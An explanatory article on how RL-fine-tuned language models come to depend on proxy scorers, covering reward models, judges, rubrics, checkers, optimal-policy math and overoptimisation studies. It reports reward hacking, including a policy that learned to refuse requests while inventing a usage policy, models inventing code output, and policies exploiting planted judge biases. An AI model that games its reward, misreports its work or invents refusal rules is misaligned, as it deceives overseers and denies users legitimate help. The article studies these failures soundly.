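# Dependence on the scorer in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

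## What is a proxy scorer, and what does it mean for a model to depend on one?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers let the model answer prompts, score each answer, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The approach spread after 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised a version that starts from human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

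Training requires too many scores for people to supply by hand, so a program supplies them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran up to 1,200 training steps with a batch size of 1,024, which comes to more than a million responses to score. A scorer is any automatic procedure that gives a response a number, and the training scorer is the one whose numbers developers train the model to raise. It is a proxy because it stands in for the true quality of the response, which nobody can compute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true quality of a response minus its score. The gap therefore cannot be computed either, and researchers estimate it indirectly, usually with another scorer.

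### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible response *y*. The base policy is the same model before reinforcement learning starts. In each training step, the policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and the scorer gives each response a number. An update rule then changes the policy's weights slightly to make responses with higher numbers more probable and those with lower numbers less probable. The next step uses the changed policy, so after enough steps the scorer is rating responses that the base policy would hardly ever have written.

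To stop the policy from wandering too far, developers usually subtract a penalty for drift. The quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where *r* is the score, averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's. It is zero when the two agree on every probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were unlikely before. The number β sets the price of drift. (The objective has an exact solution on paper, which shows how much weight each score carries.) Some teams set β to zero. Liu, Yu and colleagues did so after finding that the penalty brought no improvement, and in that case nothing in the objective except the score pulls on the policy.

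*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, covers the common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the final score of a partly written response. It makes a response more probable if it scores above the prediction and less probable if it scores below, and clips each update to keep it small. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use the additional network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes *n* responses and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

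Adding ten points to every score, or doubling every score, leaves GRPO's adjusted scores unchanged. A uniformly harsh scorer therefore trains the same policy as a uniformly lenient one. The scorer affects the policy only through the order and relative spacing of the scores it gives to answers to the same prompt.

### How a reward model learns to score

The classic scorer for chat models is the reward model, a model that developers train on preferences to output a score. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Thousands of such choices make up the training data, but a choice isn't a number, and something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

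$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A response that is one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one that is two points ahead has an 88% chance. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives the preferred response. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the preferred response is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Two reward models can therefore match on every comparison and still have very different average scores for the same responses.

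Through this process, the reward model learns what people approve of. Casper and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand trained on the judgments of people who viewed two-dimensional renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the viewers and the object because this looked the same to them. The approval also comes from particular people. OpenAI reported that roughly half of the annotators for one of its early projects were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old.

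### Judges, rubrics, checkers and classifiers

A judge is a language model that has been prompted or further trained to grade responses. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judges were small Qwen3 models trained on scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to score each response from 0 to 9. Judges are cheap and flexible, but they add a layer between the policy and the people it should serve. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

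Developers can constrain a judge by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria to mark as met or not met. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the response names the symptoms that call for an ambulance. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, the score is the share of criteria that the judge marks as met, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. A rubric makes the score easier to inspect, but it leaves things out, and a policy can meet more of the criteria while its answers get worse in ways they don't cover. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores gained 5.5 points in coverage over the untrained model but lost 28.1 points on a set of physician criteria, with the same judge marking both.

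For mathematics and code, developers often use no learned scorer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers as alternatives. A theorem prover comes close to measuring correctness itself, but an answer checker is less reliable. It extracts a piece of text from the response, tidies it and compares it with a stored answer, and it can fail at each stage. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested two rule-based checkers on a varied set of questions and found that they accepted only 47% and 58% of the correct answers. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the true answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such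 answer from 10,000 upwards. Even a flawless checker tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

Finally, a classifier outputs the probability that a text belongs to some category. Lambert notes that any classification model can supply a reward. For example, developers can reward the policy when a toxicity classifier gives a low probability of "toxic". The policy can lower that probability by avoiding a whole subject, even if no one would have found its remarks offensive.

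### When a scorer becomes a new scorer

A scorer version is everything that determines a score: weights, prompt, rubric, sampling settings, answer-parsing code and score scaling. If a team keeps its judge's weights but rewrites one line of the judge's prompt, some scores change, and so will the policy trained on them. For training and comparison, the team now has a new scorer.

Xin's study shows why "we used Math-Verify" is an incomplete description of a scorer. The study rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran them through several checkers. Two of these were configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, one set to read LaTeX (the standard notation for typesetting mathematics) and the other to read plain expressions. The LaTeX configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewritten answers and the plain one 53.8%, and they disagreed on 49.9% of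 individual pairs. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures, and adding a full stop after an expression could cause a previously accepted answer to be rejected. Xin ran no training, and real models don't produce stray full stops as often as they appear in a test suite, so the figures are little guide to how much any particular policy would suffer. Xin recommends reporting the checker's identity, version, extraction settings and runtime.

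Rubrics have the same problem. In *RubricArmor*, the judge rules on each criterion separately and code adds up the verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), the judges read the whole rubric and return a single overall rating. The two methods would be different scorers even if they used the same criteria and weights.

### Behaviour, gain and ranking

The most obvious way a model depends on its scorer is that the scorer affects what the model learns to do. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same medical questions and rubrics, and varied only the judge. The share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit was 4% for the untrained model, 16% after training against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 97% after training against gpt-oss-120b. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which only the judge changed. A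 Claude Sonnet judge gave longer responses higher marks, and more of the resulting policy's outputs reached the maximum length.

All five judges in *Judging the Judges* nonetheless improved the model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. The evaluating judge, GPT-4o mini, was also one of the five training judges, so the comparison is not quite neutral. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on the scorer while the model still makes real progress. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, but acknowledges that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the verifier. The effect of errors probably depends largely on whether they are random or follow a pattern that a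 policy can learn.

The size of the reported gain depends on which judge scores the finished policy. The rubric-trained policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained 17.7 points of coverage according to Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the training scorer, but 5.5 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a milder case. Its trained model averaged about 0.795 under both the training judge and an independent one, but the gain was smaller under the independent judge because it scored the base model higher than the training judge did, at 0.772. The independent judge scored freshly sampled responses, so some of the difference may come from sampling. Sometimes the two scorers disagree about whether the policy improved at all. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating under its own training judge rose from 1808 to 1972 over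 140 steps, while its rating under the reference judge fell from 803 to 502.

Two scorers can rank models similarly while giving them very different scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the same responses from eleven models. Their rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the untrained model got 33.7 from one judge and 54.1 from the other. Comparing a baseline score from the first judge with a trained model's score from the second could therefore show a gain of about twenty points even if training had no effect. Rankings are less reliable when the models were trained against different scorers, since each model has been optimized for a different one.

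### Reading one row of numbers

The size of a gain can depend on the scorer, as in this example with invented figures. Two scorers rate the same responses from before and after training, both on a scale from 0 to 100, but the policy is trained against only one of them.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Second scorer | 50 | 58 | 8 |

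Eight of the twenty points, or 40%, carry over to the second scorer. (Cross-scoring extends this comparison to several policies and several scorers.) The other twelve are a warning, because a policy that had learned the training scorer's quirks would produce the same pattern. They may be scorer-specific gain, which is improvement that appears under the training scorer but not in the quality the scorer is meant to measure. This row isn't enough to show that they are, because it compares the two scorers with each other and not with that quality itself.

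The second scorer may miss real improvements. *StudyBench* (2026) pairs a strict rule-based checker with a language model that reviews whatever the rules reject. Together they accepted 2,492 answers, of which the rules alone had accepted 739, or just under 30%. Suppose the rule-based checker were the second scorer for a policy that really does get 20 more questions in a hundred right. If the checker missed correct answers at the same rate throughout, it would show a gain of about six points, and the policy would look worse than the one in the table. A reference scorer is therefore a different scorer that researchers use only for evaluation and have grounds to trust more than the training scorer, though they don't assume it is correct.

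The eight points that carried over are also somewhat suspect. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small reasoning judge, and the resulting model scored very well under gpt-oss-120b, their reference scorer. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the default judge. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate.

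## How does training turn a scorer's quirks into a model's behaviour?

Even when a scorer only slightly prefers one response to another, the policy trained against it can end up producing the preferred response almost every time. The exact solution of the training objective shows that how much the preference grows depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### The policy that training aims at

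Take a single prompt, and suppose that the policy can give any probability π(*y*) to each response *y*. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

Now build a candidate policy. Multiply each base probability by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

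Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_base(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this in place of the score makes the base policy cancel, and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so π\* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, which applies to each prompt separately because the full objective is an average over prompts. The formula for π\* is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

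Suppose two teams start from the same base policy with the same β but use different scorers, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Dividing one solution by the other removes the base policy:

$$\log\pi_1(y)-\log\pi_2(y)=\frac{r_1(y)-r_2(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Apart from that constant, the policies' log-probabilities for a response differ by the difference between the scorers' scores divided by β. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.2 points in score becomes a difference of 2 in log-probability, or a factor of about 7 in probability.

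For example, suppose two scorers rate the same three answers, which are equally likely under the base policy. One scorer gives them 1, 0.8 and 0, and the other gives them 0.8, 1 and 0.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on (1, 0.8, 0), β = 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Trained on (0.8, 1, 0), β = 1 | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| Trained on (1, 0.8, 0), β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% |
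| Trained on (0.8, 1, 0), β = 0.1 | 12% | 88% | under 0.01% |

At β = 1 the two policies nearly agree. At β = 0.1 both almost never give the bad answer, which both scorers rate low, but a small difference between the scorers' ratings has led the policies to favour opposite answers among the rest. The base policy averages 0.6 under either scorer. At β = 1, the first policy gains 0.157 under its own scorer and 0.140 under the other, so about 90% of the gain carries over. At β = 0.1 it gains 0.376 and 0.224, so only about 60% carries over. Training harder, with the lower β, increased the gain under both scorers but also made the result depend more on which scorer was used.

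*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a general formula for this shortfall. If a team optimises the wrong scorer, its shortfall on the right objective is exactly β times the KL divergence from the resulting policy to the policy that optimising the right scorer would have produced. In the example, the shortfall is 0.017 at β = 1 and 0.152 at β = 0.1.

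Real training only approximates the formula, under which two answers with equal scores should keep the relative probabilities they had in the base policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an actual network usually can't represent that ideal distribution, but can easily put nearly all its probability on one correct answer. When β is small, the objective then favours the narrow policy, even though the KL penalty is there to preserve the base policy's variety. This prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that the formula understates how narrow a policy can become. If β is zero, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if its lead is small, and only the length of the run limits how far the model drifts from the base policy.

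### Which changes to a scorer reach the policy

As with GRPO, adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect on the policy, because it multiplies the numerator and *Z* by the same factor. The constant can differ between prompts, and *RLVF* (2024) uses this freedom to set the term to zero in its derivation. If a judge starts scoring every answer two points higher, but only on medical questions, the ideal policy stays the same, though the average score in the training log will rise.

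The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score in the formula has the same effect as halving β. If a team switches to a new version of a reward model that ranks responses the same way but spreads its scores twice as widely, the policy will move further from the base unless the team also changes β. GRPO removes this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, but *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that other transformations of the scores generally still affect training. For example, squaring scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 4, 16, 36 and 64, which changes GRPO's adjusted scores from −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 to −1.1, −0.6, 0.3 and 1.5. The order is the same, but GRPO now reinforces the best response more strongly and the second best less strongly. Best-of-n selection would return the same response either way, because it uses only the order.

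The division can also magnify a judge's quirks. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 produce the same adjusted scores as 0, 0, 0 and 10, so if the extra tenth of a point is a quirk, training reinforces it as strongly as a ten-point difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division. This improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores are noisy and often close together, but made little difference with a deterministic right-or-wrong checker for mathematics.

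The problem is worst when developers add a small bonus to a main reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every attempt at a task fails. The main reward is then constant and drops out, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's small weight, so a bonus meant as a nudge can determine the whole update. The normalisation also changes the effect of β. *Plan-R1* (2025) points out that scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the weight of the score relative to the KL penalty. Two teams that report the same β may therefore be restraining their policies by quite different amounts.

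### How much of a selected gain is real

Even a scorer with no systematic taste exaggerates the gains of a policy trained against it. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an error, *s* = *t* + *e*. The quality and the error are independent and follow normal distributions, and the error averages zero. Responses with high scores tend to be good, and they also tend to have lucky errors. The average true quality at a given score lies on a straight line with slope

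$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

When a procedure picks responses by score alone, therefore, only this share of the gain in score is a gain in quality. If the variances are equal, responses that score two points above average are, on average, one point better in quality. The same share applies to the ideal trained policy, which multiplies the base probabilities by exp(*s*/β). This raises the average score by (Var(*t*) + Var(*e*))/β and the average quality by Var(*t*)/β.

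A second scorer will expose the exaggeration only if its errors are its own. Give it errors of the same variance, with a correlation of ρ with the training scorer's errors. The share of the gain that appears under the second scorer is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

With both variances at 1 and ρ at 0.6, the second scorer shows 80% of the gain, although only 50% is real. It would also show 80% if the training scorer's errors had a variance of 0.25 and the second scorer's errors were unrelated to them, but then the full 80% would be real. Someone who sees only the 80% can't tell which case applies. Shared errors are a realistic concern, for instance between reward models built from the same pretraining run.

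These formulas assume that the errors are as large among excellent responses as among poor ones, and that they stay the same as the policy starts producing different kinds of responses. Under those assumptions, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, so independent normal noise can explain an inflated gain but not a policy that gets worse. Measured curves often look worse than the formulas predict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, for example, the reference rating dropped while the training rating climbed.

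Training can exploit a scorer's errors when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, with no gain in true quality. These policies produce extreme-scoring responses slightly more often. Suppose one response in a million scores above 1,000 because of a scoring fault. A policy that produces such responses five times in a thousand gains about five points on average, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.04 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Achieving the same gain through even higher, rarer scores requires less divergence. With normally distributed errors it requires more, because responses become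 rare faster than their scores grow.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for sequences with extremely high scores, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would drift by more than 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, which date from about 2023, but it is weak evidence about later ones. Judges that score from 0 to 9 and checkers that output 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, because their scores have a ceiling. Training against them still produces bad behaviour, so the size of the errors can't be the whole explanation.

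### Where the errors lie

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a model small enough to compute exactly. The model has five possible outputs, and two scorers rate them.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
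| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each scorer's largest error is overrating an output by 0.9. For scorer A, that output is *e*, which the base policy produces once in 200 tries. Scorer A also overrates *d*, another uncommon output. Scorer B's largest error is on *a*, the most common output. The base policy's true reward is 0.3085.

Under scorer A, the ideal policy at first improves as β falls. Its probability moves from the worthless *a* to *b* and *c*, which the scorer rates about right, and the true reward reaches 0.666 when β is near 0.17. As β falls further, *d* and *e* come to dominate. At β = 0.05 the true reward has fallen to 0.398, while the score has risen from 0.30 to 0.92. With best-of-n selection, the true reward also rises and then falls, peaking at 0.680 and dropping towards 0.1 as *n* grows and *e* appears in nearly every batch. Under scorer B, the true reward falls from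 the start and ends near 0.095 at β = 0.05.

An audit before training would have been misleading about these scorers. On the base policy's own outputs, scorer A is off by 0.05 on average and scorer B by 0.46. Anyone who checked a few dozen outputs would notice B's mistake. A sample of 20 would have a 44% chance of containing neither *d* nor *e*, in which case A would pass. A scorer can be very accurate on the responses the model gives before training and still be wrong about the ones that training will make common.

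Drift isn't a reliable measure of the damage either. At β = 0.05, the policy trained on B is much worse than the one trained on A, even though it has moved only about 0.5 nats from the base, compared with about 2.7 for A. Wahi does give a guarantee in terms of drift. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, the average overrating can't change by more than *M* times the square root of half the KL divergence. With *M* = 1, a drift of 0.02 nats caps the change at 0.1. At 2.7 nats the cap is above 1, which is no constraint because the change can't exceed 1 anyway. Limiting the kinds of change a policy can make also helps only against some errors. In Wahi's model, a restricted family of policies that stands in for prompt editing ends at a true reward of 0.603 under A and 0.042 under B.

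### Errors that a policy can learn

Whether a scoring error gets into a model's behaviour depends on whether some recognisable feature of the response triggers it. Purely random errors have no such trigger. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, regardless of what they look like. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, which is 0.6 times the true score, plus 0.2. Neither the scaling nor the added constant changes which answers training favours, but the random errors also add noise, which slows learning.

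Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of those studies, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always available, and introducing controlled errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also delayed it, since the model could stop using that format. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo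 padded its responses with repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. One checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The two words came with different behaviour. After opening with "Certainly!", the model went on to do the sum properly, but with "python" it tended to write code and invent the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, which is the average true quality of responses containing the trigger relative to the other responses to the same question. Common triggers led to collapse if this value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers died out if it was negative and spread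 alongside correct answers if it was positive.

One checker in the same experiments accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth. The researchers then halved the accepted range, leaving only answers on one side of the truth. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained a worse model, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

### Planting a bias in a judge

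Grading prose is harder to study than arithmetic with a trigger word, because a judge has many quirks at once and nobody knows the true quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by adding a known bias to an ordinary judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B marked each response against a rubric. Another copy checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 points if the response had it. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the sum, and tracked the rubric score separately. To check the rubric score, two of them marked responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

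The team tested four biases on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in total. The lexical bias favoured particular wording, such as "feel free" at the end of a medical answer. The tone bias favoured warm closing phrases, the self-praise bias favoured responses that praised themselves, and the format bias favoured a fixed three-part layout. The team dated exploitation from the step when the biased score had diverged from the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common among top-scoring responses. Because the cut-offs for these conditions are arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of cut-offs and used the step that came up most often.

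| Training data | Planted bias | Exploited from step | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
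| VerInstruct | Tone | never | | |
| HealthBench | Format | never | | |

The medical runs were tested on HealthBench and the others on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. The same training without a planted bias raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. Every run that exploited a planted bias scored lower than that, and both self-praise runs and all the exploited VerInstruct runs ended below the model they started from.

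The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany good responses (above 1) or bad ones (below 1) early in training. Biases with low ratios generally took longer to appear. This fits the arithmetic experiments, in which features that accompanied good answers were reinforced along with them. The order isn't perfect, and there were only six runs. Self-praise doesn't fit the pattern of rare, unhelpful triggers dying out. It accompanied worse responses from the beginning and took more than 450 steps to become established, so it would not have shown up in shorter runs, but it then did the most damage on each dataset.

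The two biases that the policy never exploited show a limit of the optimal-policy formula. Under the formula, a half-point bonus multiplies the probability of every response that earns it, however rare. But if no response in a sampled group has a warm closing phrase, none earns the bonus, and GRPO's update is the same as if the bias didn't exist. The researchers think this is what happened, since warm closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks and rigid layouts are unusual in medical answers. They think the policy might have exploited both biases with longer training. A judge's bias can therefore have no effect on one policy but shape another that already produces the favoured feature when training starts.

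Exploitation also began sooner when the bonus was larger. On the HealthBench lexical run, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards doesn't cancel this effect, because the bonus still grows relative to the rubric score. The format bias spread slowly whatever the size of the bonus, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. The layout may have been hard for the model to produce, since Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time even when told to use it.

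The team also built an auditing agent that reads a training log and estimates when exploitation began. It could see the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate rubric score or the planted bias. Running on Qwen3.5-plus, it flagged all six exploited runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average from the reference dates. Most of that error came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late but still within the range of plausible dates. Two simpler monitors, which checked a fixed sample of responses one at a time, each missed three of the six runs. The agent probably did better because it could compare early responses with late ones and notice when a friendly closing line, harmless in a single response, had started to appear everywhere.

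The comparison covered only runs in which exploitation had occurred, leaving out the two unexploited runs and the runs with an unbiased judge, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. Gupta and Joshi also list the study among those whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. The exact step numbers could easily change if the study were repeated, though the gap between 68 and 478 is too wide to be explained by the choice of cut-offs.

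## How much of a measured gain survives a change of scorer?

Early in a training run, most of a gain usually also appears under a second scorer. That share tends to shrink as training continues, and in some experiments the score from the second scorer ends up below its starting value. Two studies from 2022, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, measured this by training policies against one reward model and scoring them with another.

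### Two reward models from one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used about 140,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first reward model and kept the second for evaluation.

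The two reward models gave closely matching scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave increasingly higher scores than the other. The team repeated the test with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger reward models were more robust as training scorers. Policies trained against the small ones eventually received low scores from the largest one.

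Splitting the data exposes only some errors. If one reward model learns a quirk found only in its half of the data, the other probably won't share it. But the same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail together. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on either half could learn to give invented links high scores, and the resulting gain would look genuine in the test.

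The team also compared a reward model's predictions with the preferences of crowdworkers, who chatted with snapshots of a policy from different points in training. The crowdworkers' preferences showed much less improvement than the reward model had predicted. Part of the gap arose because the predictions came from single responses to held-out prompts, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers ran the reward model on those conversations, much of the gap disappeared. A team that changes the scorer and the prompts together can't tell which change removed the gain.

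### Over-optimisation curves

Human judgements are expensive, and a split-data test gives no reason to trust one scorer over the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided both problems by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against those. Because the gold scorer defined quality in this experiment, they could measure the true gain at any time.

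The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the training score kept climbing. The team found that a simple formula described the gold curve for each optimisation method. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let *R* be the gain in gold score. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the drift penalty in the training objective. Broadly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The reinforcement-learning formula fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

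Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain falls to zero at *d* = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching the peak means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion responses to each prompt, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. The reinforcement-learning peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

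Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Changing the size of the training scorer mainly changed β. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single value of α fitted every reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models got larger. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs, so a better scorer gives a higher and later peak.

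More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score considerably, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, though the experiment included only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had similar gaps between training and gold scores.

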